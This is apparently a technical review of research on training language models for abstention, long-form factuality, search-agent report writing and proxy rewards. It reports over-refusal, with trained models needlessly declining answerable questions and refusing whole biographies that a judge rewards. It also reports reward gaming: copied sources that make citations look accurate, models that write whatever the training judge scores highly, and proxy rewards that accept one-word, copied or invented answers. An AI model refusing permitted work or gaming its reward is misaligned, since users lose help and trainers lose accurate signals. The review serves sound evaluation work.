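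Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, measured needless refusals directly. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct first by imitation and then with GRPO. About 30% of the GRPO questions were unanswerable, such as one that asks for $x^2+y$ without defining $y$. The model earned 0.3 points for refusing an unanswerable question, plus 0.7 if it correctly identified what was missing, and lost 1 point for refusing an answerable one.

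| Version | Unanswerable questions declined (%) | Answerable questions declined (%) | Accuracy on answerable questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.4 | 18.8 | 48.8 |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 4.4 | 0.5 | 67.5 |
| Full training | 68.1 | 20.4 | 57.2 |
| Full training, no penalty for needless refusal | 82.4 | 36.2 | 46.1 |

The hallucination tax appears again in the second row. The full method corrects it, but accuracy on answerable questions is 10 points lower than after training without unanswerable questions. Prompting alone also helped a lot. When Liang and colleagues put five worked examples in the untrained model's prompt, one of them unanswerable, the model declined 59.2% of unanswerable questions, but also 23.2% of answerable ones. They say it is still unclear how well the trained behaviour transfers to open-ended tasks.

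### A model trained on short and long questions together

The strongest claim of transfer to long answers comes from *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*. A team from Peking University and Xiaomi trained Qwen3-4B and Xiaomi's MiMo-7B with a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty. Afterwards, the Qwen model declined about 30% of the questions in their FActScore test, which asks for biographies, and MiMo declined about 20%. The team attribute this to caution learned on short questions. But the training data had three parts:

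- Short questions came from TriviaQA and from competition mathematics. A quarter of the mathematics problems were unanswerable.
- Long questions with a source asked for summaries, comparisons or explanations of web texts of roughly 8,000 to 20,000 tokens.
- Long questions without a source were TriviaQA questions rewritten to be open-ended, such as a request to introduce Rafael Nadal and explain his nickname.

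The team report no run on the short questions alone, so the refusals could have come from any part of the mixture. The rewards suggest that the model learned more caution from the long questions. On short questions, a correct answer scored 1, a wrong one 0 and a refusal 0.1, so answering had a higher expected reward than refusing if the model was more than 10% sure. On long questions, a judging model gave 1 if evidence supported every claim and 0 otherwise, then subtracted up to 0.2 for sparse detail and up to 0.2 for garbled text. A refusal contains no false claims, and the judge's instructions did not require support for disclaimers, so a refusal could score about 0.8, while a detailed answer scored 1 or 0. On that reading, answering a long question had the higher expected reward only if the model was at least 80% sure that every claim was right. The team don't report what refusals actually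 scored in training.

The table gives three measures for each long-form test: the percentage of responses with no false claims, the percentage of claims that were correct, and the number of claims per response. FACTS Grounding supplies a source document, and the other two tests rely on the model's own knowledge. The team trained each model in two ways, with the judge checking either only the answer or both the answer and a summary of the reasoning.

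| Test and measure | Qwen3-4B, before | Qwen3-4B, answer checked | Qwen3-4B, summary also checked | MiMo-7B, before | MiMo-7B, answer checked | MiMo-7B, summary also checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding, no false claim (%) | 47.1 | 82.4 | 79.4 | 35.0 | 82.3 | 79.4 |
| FACTS Grounding, correct claims (%) | 83.6 | 92.6 | 93.1 | 85.2 | 95.4 | 94.0 |
| FACTS Grounding, claims per response | 8.5 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 14.2 | 6.2 | 5.4 |
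| FActScore, no false claim (%) | 5.0 | 44.0 | 44.2 | 1.0 | 21.2 | 10.0 |
| FActScore, correct claims (%) | 28.7 | 52.2 | 75.7 | 19.1 | 32.7 | 27.2 |
| FActScore, claims per response | 16.6 | 5.2 | 8.0 | 19.7 | 9.6 | 11.3 |
| LongFact, no false claim (%) | 38.0 | 74.7 | 73.0 | 32.0 | 43.0 | 51.5 |
| LongFact, correct claims (%) | 89.9 | 96.2 | 97.3 | 84.7 | 90.5 | 91.2 |
| LongFact, claims per response | 22.6 | 11.2 | 14.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

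The percentage of responses with no false claim overstates how often the trained models write error-free biographies, because it includes refusals. If Qwen declined 30% of the biographies, it wrote only about 14 error-free ones for every 100 requested, compared with 5 before training. For the MiMo model with only its answer checked, refusals may account for nearly all of the 21.2%.

Multiplying the other two measures gives the number of correct claims per response. For the Qwen model with the summary checked, this number rose from 4.8 to 6.1 on FActScore, so the biographies became both more accurate and more informative on average. On the other two tests, the model dropped correct claims along with false ones. Correct claims fell from 20.3 to 14.3 on LongFact and from 7.1 to 3.9 on FACTS Grounding, where the prompt contained the facts and extra caution could help least.

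The team describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and verbosity, and they tried to reduce it. Rewarding responses that a judge found more informative than the untrained model's added few claims. The judge kept choosing the short, accurate version, which the team attributed to false claims in the longer one. Rewarding the number of claims produced longer answers, but their accuracy was the lowest among the rewards the team compared.

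Results on checkable questions were mixed too. For the same Qwen model, wrong answers on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, fell from 70.6% to 13.0%, but correct answers also fell, from 2.7% to 1.8%. Its score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 50.0% to 47.5%. When only the answer was checked, that score fell to 43.3%, and the 2024 AIME score fell from 62.5% to 55.0%. MiMo improved on both competitions. The team suspect that their mathematics data was worse than the data Qwen's developers used.

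In another experiment, they trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question was unanswerable. When they removed the instruction from every test prompt, the model's score on unanswerable questions fell to zero. If caution disappears when one sentence is missing from the prompt, a trainer can't assume that it will carry over to a different kind of task. The team recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt.

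### Why refusing a whole biography wastes what the model knows

A question about one fact has one claim at stake, so refusing loses nothing except that claim. A biography might have forty. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right about each of thirty claims and a 40% chance for each of the other ten. If a true claim is worth +1 and a false one −1, the expected results are:

| Response | True claims | False claims | Value |
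|---|---|---|---|
| All forty claims | 32.5 | 7.5 | 25 |
| The thirty likely claims | 28.5 | 1.5 | 27 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best response applies the one-half threshold to each claim separately. If the reward applies it to the whole answer instead, the best response changes. Assuming the claims are independent, even the thirty likely ones have only a 21% chance of all being true, so a model that earned +1 for a biography with no errors and −1 for one with any would do better to refuse.

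Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, train models to make this choice within an answer. Their method, calibration-aware generation, lets the model think through everything it might say but include only the parts it judges reliable. They build the training examples in four steps:

1. The model writes its reasoning and a long answer to a question.
2. VeriScore calculates the share of supported claims in each reasoning step.
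3. Each step gets a label, "reliable" if the share reaches a threshold and "unreliable" if it doesn't. Steps with nothing to check get a third label.
4. GPT-5 rewrites the answer, keeping what the reliable steps support, softening or dropping what depends on unreliable ones, and adding nothing new.

The model then learns to write the reasoning, the labels and the revised answer by imitating examples for 5,000 questions that need long factual answers. It does not need to search when it answers a user. Smaller models go through a second stage, in which a larger trained model corrects their own output token by token.

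The best thresholds in step 3 were around 0.4 to 0.5. Luo and colleagues justify a threshold with the same calculation as for short answers. If a true claim gains $u_1$ and a false one loses $u_2$, including a claim has positive expected value when its probability of being true is above $u_2/(u_1+u_2)$. They also show that if the estimated probability is off by at most $\epsilon$, the expected loss per decision is at most $(u_1+u_2)\epsilon$. However, their labels cover whole reasoning steps, which can contain several claims. At a threshold of 0.4, a step with two supported claims and three unsupported ones still counts as reliable.

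The table compares the method with training that teaches the model to decline whole questions. Scores are averages over five long-form tests, and the combined score is the harmonic mean of VeriScore's precision and recall.

| Model | Training | Precision | Recall | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 60.2 | 79.4 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Whole-answer abstention | 32.5 | 32.1 | 30.2 |
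| Qwen3-8B | Calibration-aware, first stage | 70.8 | 73.1 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Calibration-aware, both stages | 69.7 | 76.8 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 62.7 | 79.9 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | Whole-answer abstention | 47.3 | 47.3 | 44.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | Calibration-aware, first stage | 72.5 | 78.8 | 73.1 |

Refusing to answer at all looks very bad here partly because of the scoring. A response with no supported claims gets a combined score of 0, and the low precision suggests that refusals also got 0 for precision. The Peking and Xiaomi team counted a refusal as fully correct, so the same refusal could raise a model's score in their paper and lower it in this one. When comparing such results, it helps to look first at the refusal rate, then at accuracy on the questions the model answered.

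The gains from calibration-aware generation are more convincing, because precision rose by about 10 points while recall fell only slightly. Recall may not reflect all the lost content, though, because Luo and colleagues cap it at 1 once a response has as many supported claims as is typical for the test. A very full answer can therefore lose true claims without a lower score, and the trained models' answers were 56% to 63% shorter. The models may also have learned to write what GPT-5 scores highly, since GPT-5 wrote the training answers and also ran VeriScore in the final tests.

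The reliability labels affect what the model writes. When Luo and colleagues changed "unreliable" labels to "reliable" in the reasoning, the answers became longer, and the opposite change made them shorter. But part of the benefit comes just from imitating the filtered answers. Qwen3-14B trained on those answers without the labels averaged 69.7, which is 2.2 points above the untrained model. The full first stage raised the average by 5.6 points.

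## Whether search agents trained on short questions can write research reports

Language models trained to search the web by answering short questions can also write reports that cover much of the right material, at least if they are larger and newer models. Their reports lack citations, and agents trained directly on report writing score higher. Training on reports seems to transfer somewhat better to short answers than the reverse, but the model in the main experiment had already been trained on short answers before it was trained on reports.

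### How a search agent learns

A search agent is a language model that can call tools, such as a web search, while it works on a question. In *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, a team at the company Pokee AI trained one from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as follows:

1. The model receives a question and instructions for two tools. It writes some reasoning, then a tool call.
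2. The search tool returns web addresses with short descriptions. The reading tool opens an address and uses a small language model to extract what the agent asked for.
3. The result joins the text the model has in front of it, and the model continues. It has up to ten turns.
4. The model writes an answer in a marked field, and only this answer earns a reward. A run that ends without one scores zero.

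The team first used word-overlap F1 as the reward, which can give a wrong answer a high score. If the reference is "12 March 1947", the answer "13 March 1947" shares two of three words and scores 0.67. They then changed only the reward, using Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a cheap language model, to judge whether the answer meant the same as the reference. Over three training runs, this reward produced a clearly better agent than F1 did. Together with a different training algorithm and cleaner data, it raised average accuracy on ten sets of questions from 61.4% to 69.9%.

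A related Gemini model graded the final test, which might have favoured the new reward. But training with GPT-5 Nano instead worked about as well, and the team agreed with most of the 100 test verdicts they checked by hand. With model feedback, a small bonus for giving any answer made almost no difference, whereas Xu and colleagues' agents, which were trained on F1, stopped answering until they faced a penalty.

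The team acknowledge that all the questions in this experiment had short answers, so the result doesn't show whether model feedback also leads to better reports.

### What a report needs besides the answer

*QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical training question for search agents: who designed the house where the author of *The Catcher in the Rye* lived for decades? To answer it, the agent may read a dozen pages and keep only one name. To write a report, it has to decide which findings matter, reconcile sources that disagree, cite a source for each claim and organize the material so that readers can follow it. *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026) adds handling uncertainty to this list, and notes that a report can succeed on one of these points and fail on another.

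Better searching doesn't automatically improve the rest of a report. In *DEER* (2025), a benchmark of expert reports, models with web search scored higher on the information in their reports, but reasoning models without search scored higher on the other measures of quality. Some developers therefore train writing separately. In one stage of the recipe in *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), the model trains on reports by human experts, such as financial analyses, without the searches behind them.

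### Short-trained agents on long-form benchmarks

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) argue in *DR Tulu* that training on short checkable questions does not extend to realistic long-form research. The team, from the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and other institutions, trained DR Tulu, an 8-billion-parameter agent, to write reports with citations. They compared it with agents from 2025 that had been trained mainly on short questions.

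The evaluation used four long-form benchmarks: SQAv2 for scientific literature, HealthBench for medical questions, ResearchQA for questions from many academic fields, and DeepResearch Bench for general topics. Judging models scored the responses against lists of criteria. The SQAv2 score averages four parts: coverage of the criteria, relevance, citation precision, and citation recall. The other open agents gave no citations, so they scored zero on both citation parts.

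The table gives the average over the four benchmarks, and then the same average with the citation parts of SQAv2 left out. Both columns are calculated from the scores on each benchmark. (For the supervised version of DR Tulu, the paper prints an average of 53.9, which doesn't match its own four scores.)

| Agent | Main training | Average | Average without citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, one search | None | 36.6 | 46.7 |
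| Qwen3-8B, DR Tulu's tools | None | 31.9 | 34.5 |
| Search-R1-7B | Short questions | 14.9 | 20.4 |
| ASearcher-Web-7B | Short questions | 10.3 | 17.0 |
| WebExplorer-8B | Short questions | 44.4 | 55.1 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch-30B | Short questions | 50.0 | 61.6 |
| DR Tulu-8B, supervised stage | Both formats | 54.5 | 58.0 |
| DR Tulu-8B, final | Both, then long only | 65.6 | 67.4 |

Search-R1 and ASearcher fit the claim well. On SQAv2, their answers were mostly relevant but scored only 9.7 and 13.7 out of 100 for coverage, compared with 92.4 for the final DR Tulu. A model that stops after a brief answer would score this way.

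The other two agents don't fit it. Tongyi DeepResearch, from Alibaba, scored 89.5 for coverage on SQAv2, and WebExplorer scored 78.6. DR Tulu leads Tongyi by 41.8 points on that benchmark, but citations account for 40.5 of them. Without the citation scores, its average lead across the four benchmarks shrinks from 15.6 points to 5.8. That is still a good result for a much smaller model, but it doesn't show that an agent trained on short questions can't write reports.

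### What the comparison leaves open

A fair test of the reward would start from one model and change nothing else. Here the agents differ in almost everything:

- **Starting model.** DR Tulu and WebExplorer both began as Qwen3-8B, but Search-R1 and ASearcher began as older Qwen2.5 models. Shao and colleagues don't report how those older models wrote before training, so the low scores may not be a loss at all.
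- **Supervised data.** Before any reinforcement learning, DR Tulu imitated about 16,000 examples, most of them written by GPT-5. This stage added 22.6 points to the average of the untrained model with the same tools, and reinforcement learning added 11.1. The first stage took 136 hours of GPU time and the second about 27,000.
- **Instructions and software.** Shao and colleagues gave the other agents the benchmarks' own prompts and asked for full reports, but ran them with their developers' code. DR Tulu used software built for cited reports.

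Software alone can greatly change an agent's score. WebThinker-32B, another agent in the comparison, has a default mode and a report mode that guides the model through a fixed writing procedure. The report mode raised one version's average score from 28.9 to 50.2 and made its answers on SQAv2 48 times as long. An agent that writes three sentences by default may therefore be able to write a report if the software prompts it appropriately.

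The closest comparison with an untrained model is between WebExplorer and Qwen3-8B. Excluding citation scores, WebExplorer averaged 55.1, while Qwen3-8B averaged 46.7 with a single search and 34.5 with DR Tulu's tools. This suggests that training on short questions improved WebExplorer's reports, although WebExplorer also had different tools. Qwen3-8B wrote worse reports with more tools, so some of WebExplorer's gain may come from learning to handle search results.

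*AgenticRag-R1* (2026) describes another possible case of transfer to reports. Its agent scored 43.6 for report quality on DeepResearch Bench, compared with 42.2 for ReACT, a standard loop of reasoning and tool calls. The paper presents its agent's score as generalisation beyond question answering, but a gap of 1.4 points on 100 tasks is weak evidence. The agent's citation accuracy improved more, from 23.8% to 32.3%.

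### Evolving rubrics

Reports have no reference answer, so Shao and colleagues based the training reward on a rubric for each question. A rubric written in advance can miss facts its writer didn't know and faults nobody expected, so their method, reinforcement learning with evolving rubrics, revises the criteria during training.

1. **Initial criteria.** Before training, a program searches the web for each question. A language model reads the results and writes criteria that a good answer should meet. These stay in use throughout.
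2. **Rollouts.** At each training step, the policy writes eight reports per question, searching as it goes.
3. **New criteria.** GPT-4.1 receives the question, the eight reports, the search results behind them and the existing criteria. It compares the reports and writes up to five new criteria. Positive ones describe strengths or newly found facts that the rubric lacked. Negative ones describe faults, such as copying sources word for word to make the citations look accurate.
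4. **Scoring.** A cheaper model, GPT-4.1 mini, gives each report 0, 0.5 or 1 on every criterion.
5. **Pruning.** The program deletes any added criterion on which all eight reports scored the same. It ranks the others by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps the top five.

The rubric score of report $y$ on question $x$ is

$$S(x,y)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,J(c_k,y)}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0}w_k},$$

where $c_k$ is a criterion, $w_k$ its weight and $J$ the judge's score. Negative criteria have negative weights and don't count in the denominator. Suppose a rubric has two positive criteria with weight 1 and one negative criterion with weight −1. A report that meets the first, half meets the second and has the fault scores $(1+0.5-1)/2=0.25$. Without the fault it would score 0.75.

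A criterion on which every report scores the same has no effect under GRPO, so keeping it would only add eight more calls to the judge. But a high standard deviation can also come from an inconsistent judge, and the ranking doesn't separate that from real differences in quality.

Shao and colleagues illustrate the method with one question, which asked for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation, a technique in which a model answers from retrieved documents. The only initial criterion was that the survey mention the first paper on the subject. During training, some of the surveys contained Python code. GPT-4.1 detected this and added a criterion against irrelevant code, and the code became less common than in a run with a fixed rubric.

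The revisions made a modest difference on the benchmarks. Removing them lowered the average score by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training went on. Most of the improvement from reinforcement learning therefore came from rewarding long answers for 4,000 steps, rather than from the revisions. The method also did not depend on a stronger model's judgement. After 1,000 steps, the average was 59.6 with the GPT models as rubric writer and judge, and 58.3 with Qwen3-8B in both roles.

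The reward also had a separate part for citations. Shao and colleagues turned it off after 650 steps because it slowed training, and a comparison up to step 1,300 showed no loss without it. Citations got worse later in the main run, which the comparison had been too short to show, and the researchers turned the citation reward back on at step 3,350.

A high rubric score in training did not guarantee a good agent, either. When reinforcement learning started directly from Qwen3-8B, without the supervised stage, the model earned the highest training reward but did much worse on the benchmarks. Shao and colleagues suspect that the model learned to write whatever the training judge scored highly, or that the training criteria differed too much from the benchmarks' criteria.

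### From long reports to short answers

DR Tulu's reinforcement learning used only long-form questions, about 9,000 of them. Its short answers still improved slightly. GPT-4.1 judged whether each answer was correct.

| Version | SimpleQA | 2Wiki | WebWalkerQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with the same tools | 70.5 | 44.0 | 27.9 | 47.5 |
| After the supervised stage | 75.5 | 66.5 | 31.9 | 58.0 |
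| After long-form reinforcement learning | 75.9 | 68.9 | 39.0 | 61.3 |

The average rose by 3.3 points, and WebWalkerQA contributed more than two thirds of that. The gains of 0.4 and 2.4 points on the other two tests are within the sampling error for 1,000 questions. WebWalkerQA requires an agent to navigate websites, so the model may have become better at searching rather than at giving short answers, and both short answers and reports need searching.

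The supervised stage had already raised the short-form average by 10.5 points, and about 5,800 of its examples, more than a third, had short answers. Long-form training therefore only had to preserve a skill the model already had. DR Tulu's instructions also allow a separate, marked short answer when the question calls for one. The result doesn't show that training on reports alone would produce a good question-answering agent.

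DR Tulu did worse in a test by Xie and colleagues, who ran it on Mind2Web 2. The tasks in this benchmark have checkable requirements and call for a citation for each fact. DR Tulu completed 1.6% of them, while Tongyi DeepResearch completed 16.7%. The answers are longer than a name or a number, so this isn't quite a test of short answers. But it does show that an agent trained to write reports can still be poor at meeting exact requirements. One reason may be that DR Tulu searches less. On SQAv2, it averaged 4.3 tool calls per question, while Tongyi averaged 23.

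### Agents trained on both formats

Xie and colleagues trained QUEST both on tasks with requirements that a program could check against evidence and on tasks that called for open-ended reports. They applied the recipe to Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model that Tongyi DeepResearch started from, which allows a fairer comparison than the one with DR Tulu.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Tongyi, single-answer data | QUEST-30B, both formats |
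|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | Obscure facts | 43.4 | 37.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 32.9 | 24.6 |
| GAIA | Multi-step questions | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Mind2Web 2 | Exact requirements with citations | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| DeepResearch Bench | Reports | 40.5 | 45.3 |
| LiveResearchBench | Reports | 56.3 | 74.1 |

Each agent did better on the kind of task it was trained on. Xie and colleagues conclude that the training data determines what an agent can do, and that training on single answers doesn't generalise to a wider range of research tasks. The table supports a milder claim, because Tongyi's reports were worse than QUEST's but far from useless. The recipes also differ in more than their mix of tasks. For example, QUEST summarises its notes when its context fills up.

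Tongyi DeepResearch, which was trained on single answers, did the research for QUEST's supervised examples, including the reports, and GPT-5.2 then polished the final text. Tongyi DeepResearch's search skills evidently transferred well enough to find material for reports, but Xie and colleagues wanted a different model for the writing.

With a newer 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, training on a mix of checkable tasks and reports still made some results worse at each stage. Supervised training, where about four fifths of the examples were for checkable tasks, improved most of the checkable benchmarks but made reports worse than before training. Reinforcement learning then improved the reports substantially but slightly lowered the scores on Humanity's Last Exam and GAIA. Three quarters of the tasks in that stage were checkable, so a minority of report tasks seems to have been enough to improve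 reports once the reward covered report quality.

Model size affected short-answer performance and report writing differently. A 2-billion-parameter version, trained only by imitation, did well on Humanity's Last Exam and GAIA but wrote much worse reports than the larger versions.

### Which direction transfers better

The best evidence on the direction of transfer comes from Shao and colleagues' ablation of DR Tulu's supervised stage, which kept the starting model and tools the same. Removing the short examples barely changed report scores but noticeably lowered accuracy on short questions, especially on 2Wiki. Removing the long examples substantially lowered scores on all the long-form benchmarks. The long set was nearly twice as large as the short one, but the size difference probably doesn't explain the result, since 5% of the full mixture, about 800 examples, was enough for large gains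 on reports.

Neither format could replace the other in that experiment. The main evidence that transfer is stronger from long to short is the reinforcement-learning result, where short-answer performance held steady or improved without further training on short questions. None of these studies included the matching experiment, which would be to train DR Tulu's supervised model on short questions alone and check how its reports changed.

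The tests' scoring also favours transfer from long reports to short answers. A judge can mark a short question correct when the right name appears in a full paragraph, but a one-name report can't score highly on coverage. An agent that always wrote at length could therefore do well on both kinds of test, even if users who asked for a date had to find it in a page of text. For example, when Shao and colleagues asked Ai2 ScholarQA, a fixed report-writing system, to name two scientists in fewer than ten words, it replied with two full sentences and their citations.

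Search agents thus probably transfer better from long-form to short-form tasks than the reverse, but by an unknown margin. A developer who needs both formats should include examples of both in the supervised stage, since leaving either out made results measurably worse.

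## How to build a reward for long answers out of short ones

Training on long-form tasks requires a way to score answers that have no single correct wording. One method is to check whether a reader can recover a known short answer from the long text. A model trained this way wrote better long answers than before, but a one-word answer would probably pass the same check, so the reward may not be what kept the model writing in full sentences. Three other methods also replace judging the quality of long text with an easier check, and each leaves part of the text unscored.

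### How Dual-GRPO works

Dual-GRPO is the reinforcement-learning part of CANOE, the method from Si and colleagues. It handles each training question as follows:

1. The model receives a passage, a question and instructions to write three things in order: its reasoning, a long answer in complete sentences, and a short answer. Each goes between its own markers. The model produces seven such rollouts.
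2. A program compares the short answer with the reference and gives 1 point for an exact match.
3. The program replaces the passage with the long answer and puts the same question to the model again. If the model now gives the correct short answer, the long answer earns 1 point. This is the proxy reward.
4. A rollout with all the markers in place earns 1 more point.
5. GRPO calculates the advantage of each rollout from its total, which ranges from 0 to 3.

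With $c$ for the passage, $q$ for the question, $a$ for the reference answer and $\ell$ for the long answer, the reward is

$$R=\mathbf{1}[s(c,q)=a]+\mathbf{1}[s(\ell,q)=a]+R_{\text{format}},$$

where $s(\cdot,q)$ is the short answer the model gives when it has that text in front of it. The method needs no human ratings and no reward model, only a second, brief pass through the model for each rollout.

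### The training questions

The questions use facts about people, places and works from the 1,000 most visited Wikipedia pages. The facts cover 41 relations, such as spouse, capital and country of origin. GPT-4o wrote four kinds of passages about these facts, each roughly 150 words long. The last two columns of the table give the Llama-3-8B model's scores when Si and colleagues replaced one kind with simpler questions. With the full mixture, the model scored 74.6 for faithfulness and 79.7 for quality.

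| Passage | Questions | What the model has to do | Faithfulness without it | Quality without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | 2,000 | Find an answer that the passage states | not tested | not tested |
| Reasoning required | 2,000 | Combine two to four facts | 71.7 | 75.3 |
| Inconsistent | 1,000 | Find the relevant text among up to three passages in random order | 70.2 | 72.5 |
| Counterfactual | 5,000 | Follow a passage that contradicts common knowledge | 69.7 | 73.7 |

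Each kind of question seems to help, although the differences come from single training runs. With all three reduced mixtures, the model still scored well above its starting 66.6 for faithfulness and 64.3 for quality, so none of the three harder kinds is needed to prevent the collapse into fragments that plain GRPO caused.

### Results on long answers

The Llama model improved on all three long-form tasks.

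| Task | Quality before | Quality after | Faithfulness before | Faithfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of news articles | 70.9 | 85.8 | 64.2 | 74.4 |
| Simplified texts | 82.9 | 87.8 | 77.1 | 84.4 |
| Answers of two or three sentences | 39.2 | 65.5 | 58.5 | 64.9 |
| Average | 64.3 | 79.7 | 66.6 | 74.6 |

Quality rose most on answering questions about a passage, the task most similar to the training. Qwen-2.5 models improved too, from 74.3 to 82.3 with 7 billion parameters and from 79.1 to 85.0 with 14 billion.

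Training with the proxy reward also produced more faithful summaries than one method that trains on summaries directly. Si and colleagues used SCOPE, which teaches a model to prefer faithful summaries to unfaithful ones, to train the same Llama model on 10,000 of the news articles. That model's summaries scored 70.3 for faithfulness, compared with 74.4 for the Dual-GRPO model, which had not trained on any summaries.

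For the human evaluation, three PhD students compared the Llama model's answers before and after training on 90 prompts, 30 from each task. They judged readability, faithfulness, helpfulness and naturalness separately and settled each comparison by majority vote. Si and colleagues conclude that training made the answers more faithful and preserved their quality. They don't mention hiding which model wrote which answer. With 90 prompts, the 95% interval around a win rate near 50% extends about 10 points either way, or about 18 points for the 30 prompts of a single task.

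The automatic scores can also miss problems. MiniCheck is more likely to pass copied sentences than original ones, and the paper gives no figures on copying. The quality score can miss a poor choice of content. For example, the trained model's summary of the comedy-club article is seven sentences long and includes the clubs' income from drinks and dinners. It also uses the phrase "The passage also mentions", which suits an answer about a passage better than a summary.

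Part of the 15-point gain in quality may come from the prompt, because Si and colleagues tested the trained model with its three-part training prompt and the starting model without it. Testing the starting model with the same prompt would show how much of the gain came from training.

For real applications, Si and colleagues recommend showing users the long answer even when the question is short. On eight sets of short questions, the Llama model's long answers contained the reference answer 74.1% of the time, compared with 65.1% for its short answers. The long answers therefore usually include the fact the user asked for, but this measure favours longer text, so the 9-point difference doesn't prove that they are more accurate.

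### What the proxy reward accepts

The formula for the proxy reward doesn't support Si and colleagues' argument that a long answer must be faithful, easy to understand and made of complete sentences to earn the reward. The analysis below is based on the formula, not on an experiment from the paper.

Suppose a counterfactual passage gives Italy as Super Mario's country of origin, so the reference answer is "Italy". Five invented rollouts all have the correct format and the short answer "Italy", and differ only in their long answers. The table shows the proxy reward each would probably earn.

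| Long answer | Proxy reward | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario originated from Italy. | 1 | 3 | +0.5 |
| Italy | 1 | 3 | +0.5 |
| A copy of the whole passage | 1 | 3 | +0.5 |
| Super Mario originated from Italy and first appeared in 1995. (The passage has no such date.) | 1 | 3 | +0.5 |
| Super Mario is a popular video game character. | 0 | 2 | −2.0 |

The proxy reward penalises only the last answer, which leaves out the country. A model reading that answer would have to rely on memory and would say "Japan", which is wrong under the counterfactual passage. With an ordinary passage, the model could have remembered the right answer, and the empty sentence would have earned the point. But an answer that is a single word, copies the passage or contains an invented date scores as well as a good sentence. The same model writes the long answer and reads it back, so the text needs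 to be clear only to that model.

We can't tell from the rewards at the end of training whether the model used any of these shortcuts. The Llama model's short answers were correct 70.3% of the time, its long answers earned the proxy reward 66.1% of the time, and 99.4% of its rollouts had the right format. The first two figures would be nearly equal if every long answer copied the passage, because the model would read the same text twice. They would also be close if every long answer were just a name.

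The model may have kept writing full sentences because Dual-GRPO has separate fields for the short and long answers. Plain GRPO scored its only answer field by exact match, so a full sentence lost the reward. Dual-GRPO applies exact match only to the short answer and doesn't penalise sentences in the long one, so the reward doesn't discourage the model from following the instruction to write complete sentences, as it did at the start of training.

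Exact match may improve the long answer without the proxy reward. The model writes the long answer first, so a long answer that names the right country makes a correct short answer more likely. GRPO then reinforces every token in the rollout, including the long answer. The proxy reward might therefore add little, although it could still help when the model writes a good short answer after a vague long one.

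### The missing ablation

The published ablation can't distinguish these explanations because it simultaneously removes the second answer field, the proxy reward, and the system prompt's instruction to write complete sentences.

In early runs, Si and colleagues added a reward based on the length of the long answer, to discourage the model from copying the passage. They found no significant difference in task performance, but they do not report the reward formula or the scores. Length would be a weak test for copying, because many of the training passages are no longer than a detailed answer.

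Five runs would separate the causes. All would start from the same model, use the same 10,000 questions, and include the same instruction to answer in complete sentences.

| Run | Answer fields | Reward for the long or only answer | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One | Exact match | Does the model collapse even with the instruction to write complete sentences? |
| B | Two | None | Is a separate field for the short answer enough? |
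| C | Two | 1 if it contains the reference answer | Can a simple text search replace the second reading? |
| D | Two | Proxy reward | How well does the full method do? |
| E | One | Proxy reward only | Does the proxy reward work without a second field? |

In runs B, C and D, the short answer would still earn its point by exact match. Comparing A with B would show the effect of the separate field, and comparing B with D would show the effect of the proxy reward. If the analysis above is right, the model in run B will keep writing sentences. If it produces fragments and the model in run D doesn't, the proxy reward prevents the collapse, and Si and colleagues are right about its importance.

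The test should include both summaries and questions, each tried with the training prompt and with a neutral one. A model may write well only when the prompt provides a field for the long answer, and a developer would need to know this before leaving that template out of a finished product. Besides quality, the useful measures are length, coverage of key points and the share of copied text, each over several training runs.

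Until someone does this, a developer with only short reference answers can reasonably start with two fields, which require little beyond some extra text in each rollout. The proxy reward is a sensible addition, but its score shouldn't count as evidence that the long answers are good.

### Scoring a text by the forecasts it supports

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) also scores a long text by what a reader can learn from it. The reader gives probabilities rather than a single answer, so the model writing the text gets a higher reward when it expresses the right amount of doubt. A model is linguistically calibrated if the confidence it expresses matches how often it is right. For example, about 60% of the claims it makes with 60% confidence should be true.

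The training data came from TriviaQA. A language model turned each trivia question into a request for a paragraph on the same subject. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, wrote the paragraph. A reader model then received the original question and the paragraph, listed the possible answers it found there and gave each a probability. The reward is

$$R=\log f(x,z)_y-\lambda\,\Big|1-\sum_{y'}f(x,z)_{y'}\Big|,$$

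where $x$ is the question, $z$ the paragraph, $y$ the correct answer and $f(x,z)_{y'}$ the probability the reader gives to answer $y'$. The second term, with $\lambda$ above 1, penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1.

The logarithm penalizes false confidence. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the model's answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the paragraph leads the reader to assign probabilities of 60% and 40%, the expected reward is $0.6\ln0.6+0.4\ln0.4\approx-0.67$. If it leads the reader to 99% and 1%, the expected reward is about −1.85. The expected reward is highest at 60% and 40%, so the model has an incentive to convey its uncertainty accurately.

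Before this stage, the model had to learn to express confidence. Band and colleagues sampled many paragraphs for each request and had a stronger language model merge them into one. A claim that appeared in nine out of ten paragraphs would get a confidence of about 90%. They trained the Llama model to imitate the merged paragraphs, then applied reinforcement learning using PPO, with a KL penalty to limit over-optimisation against the reader model.

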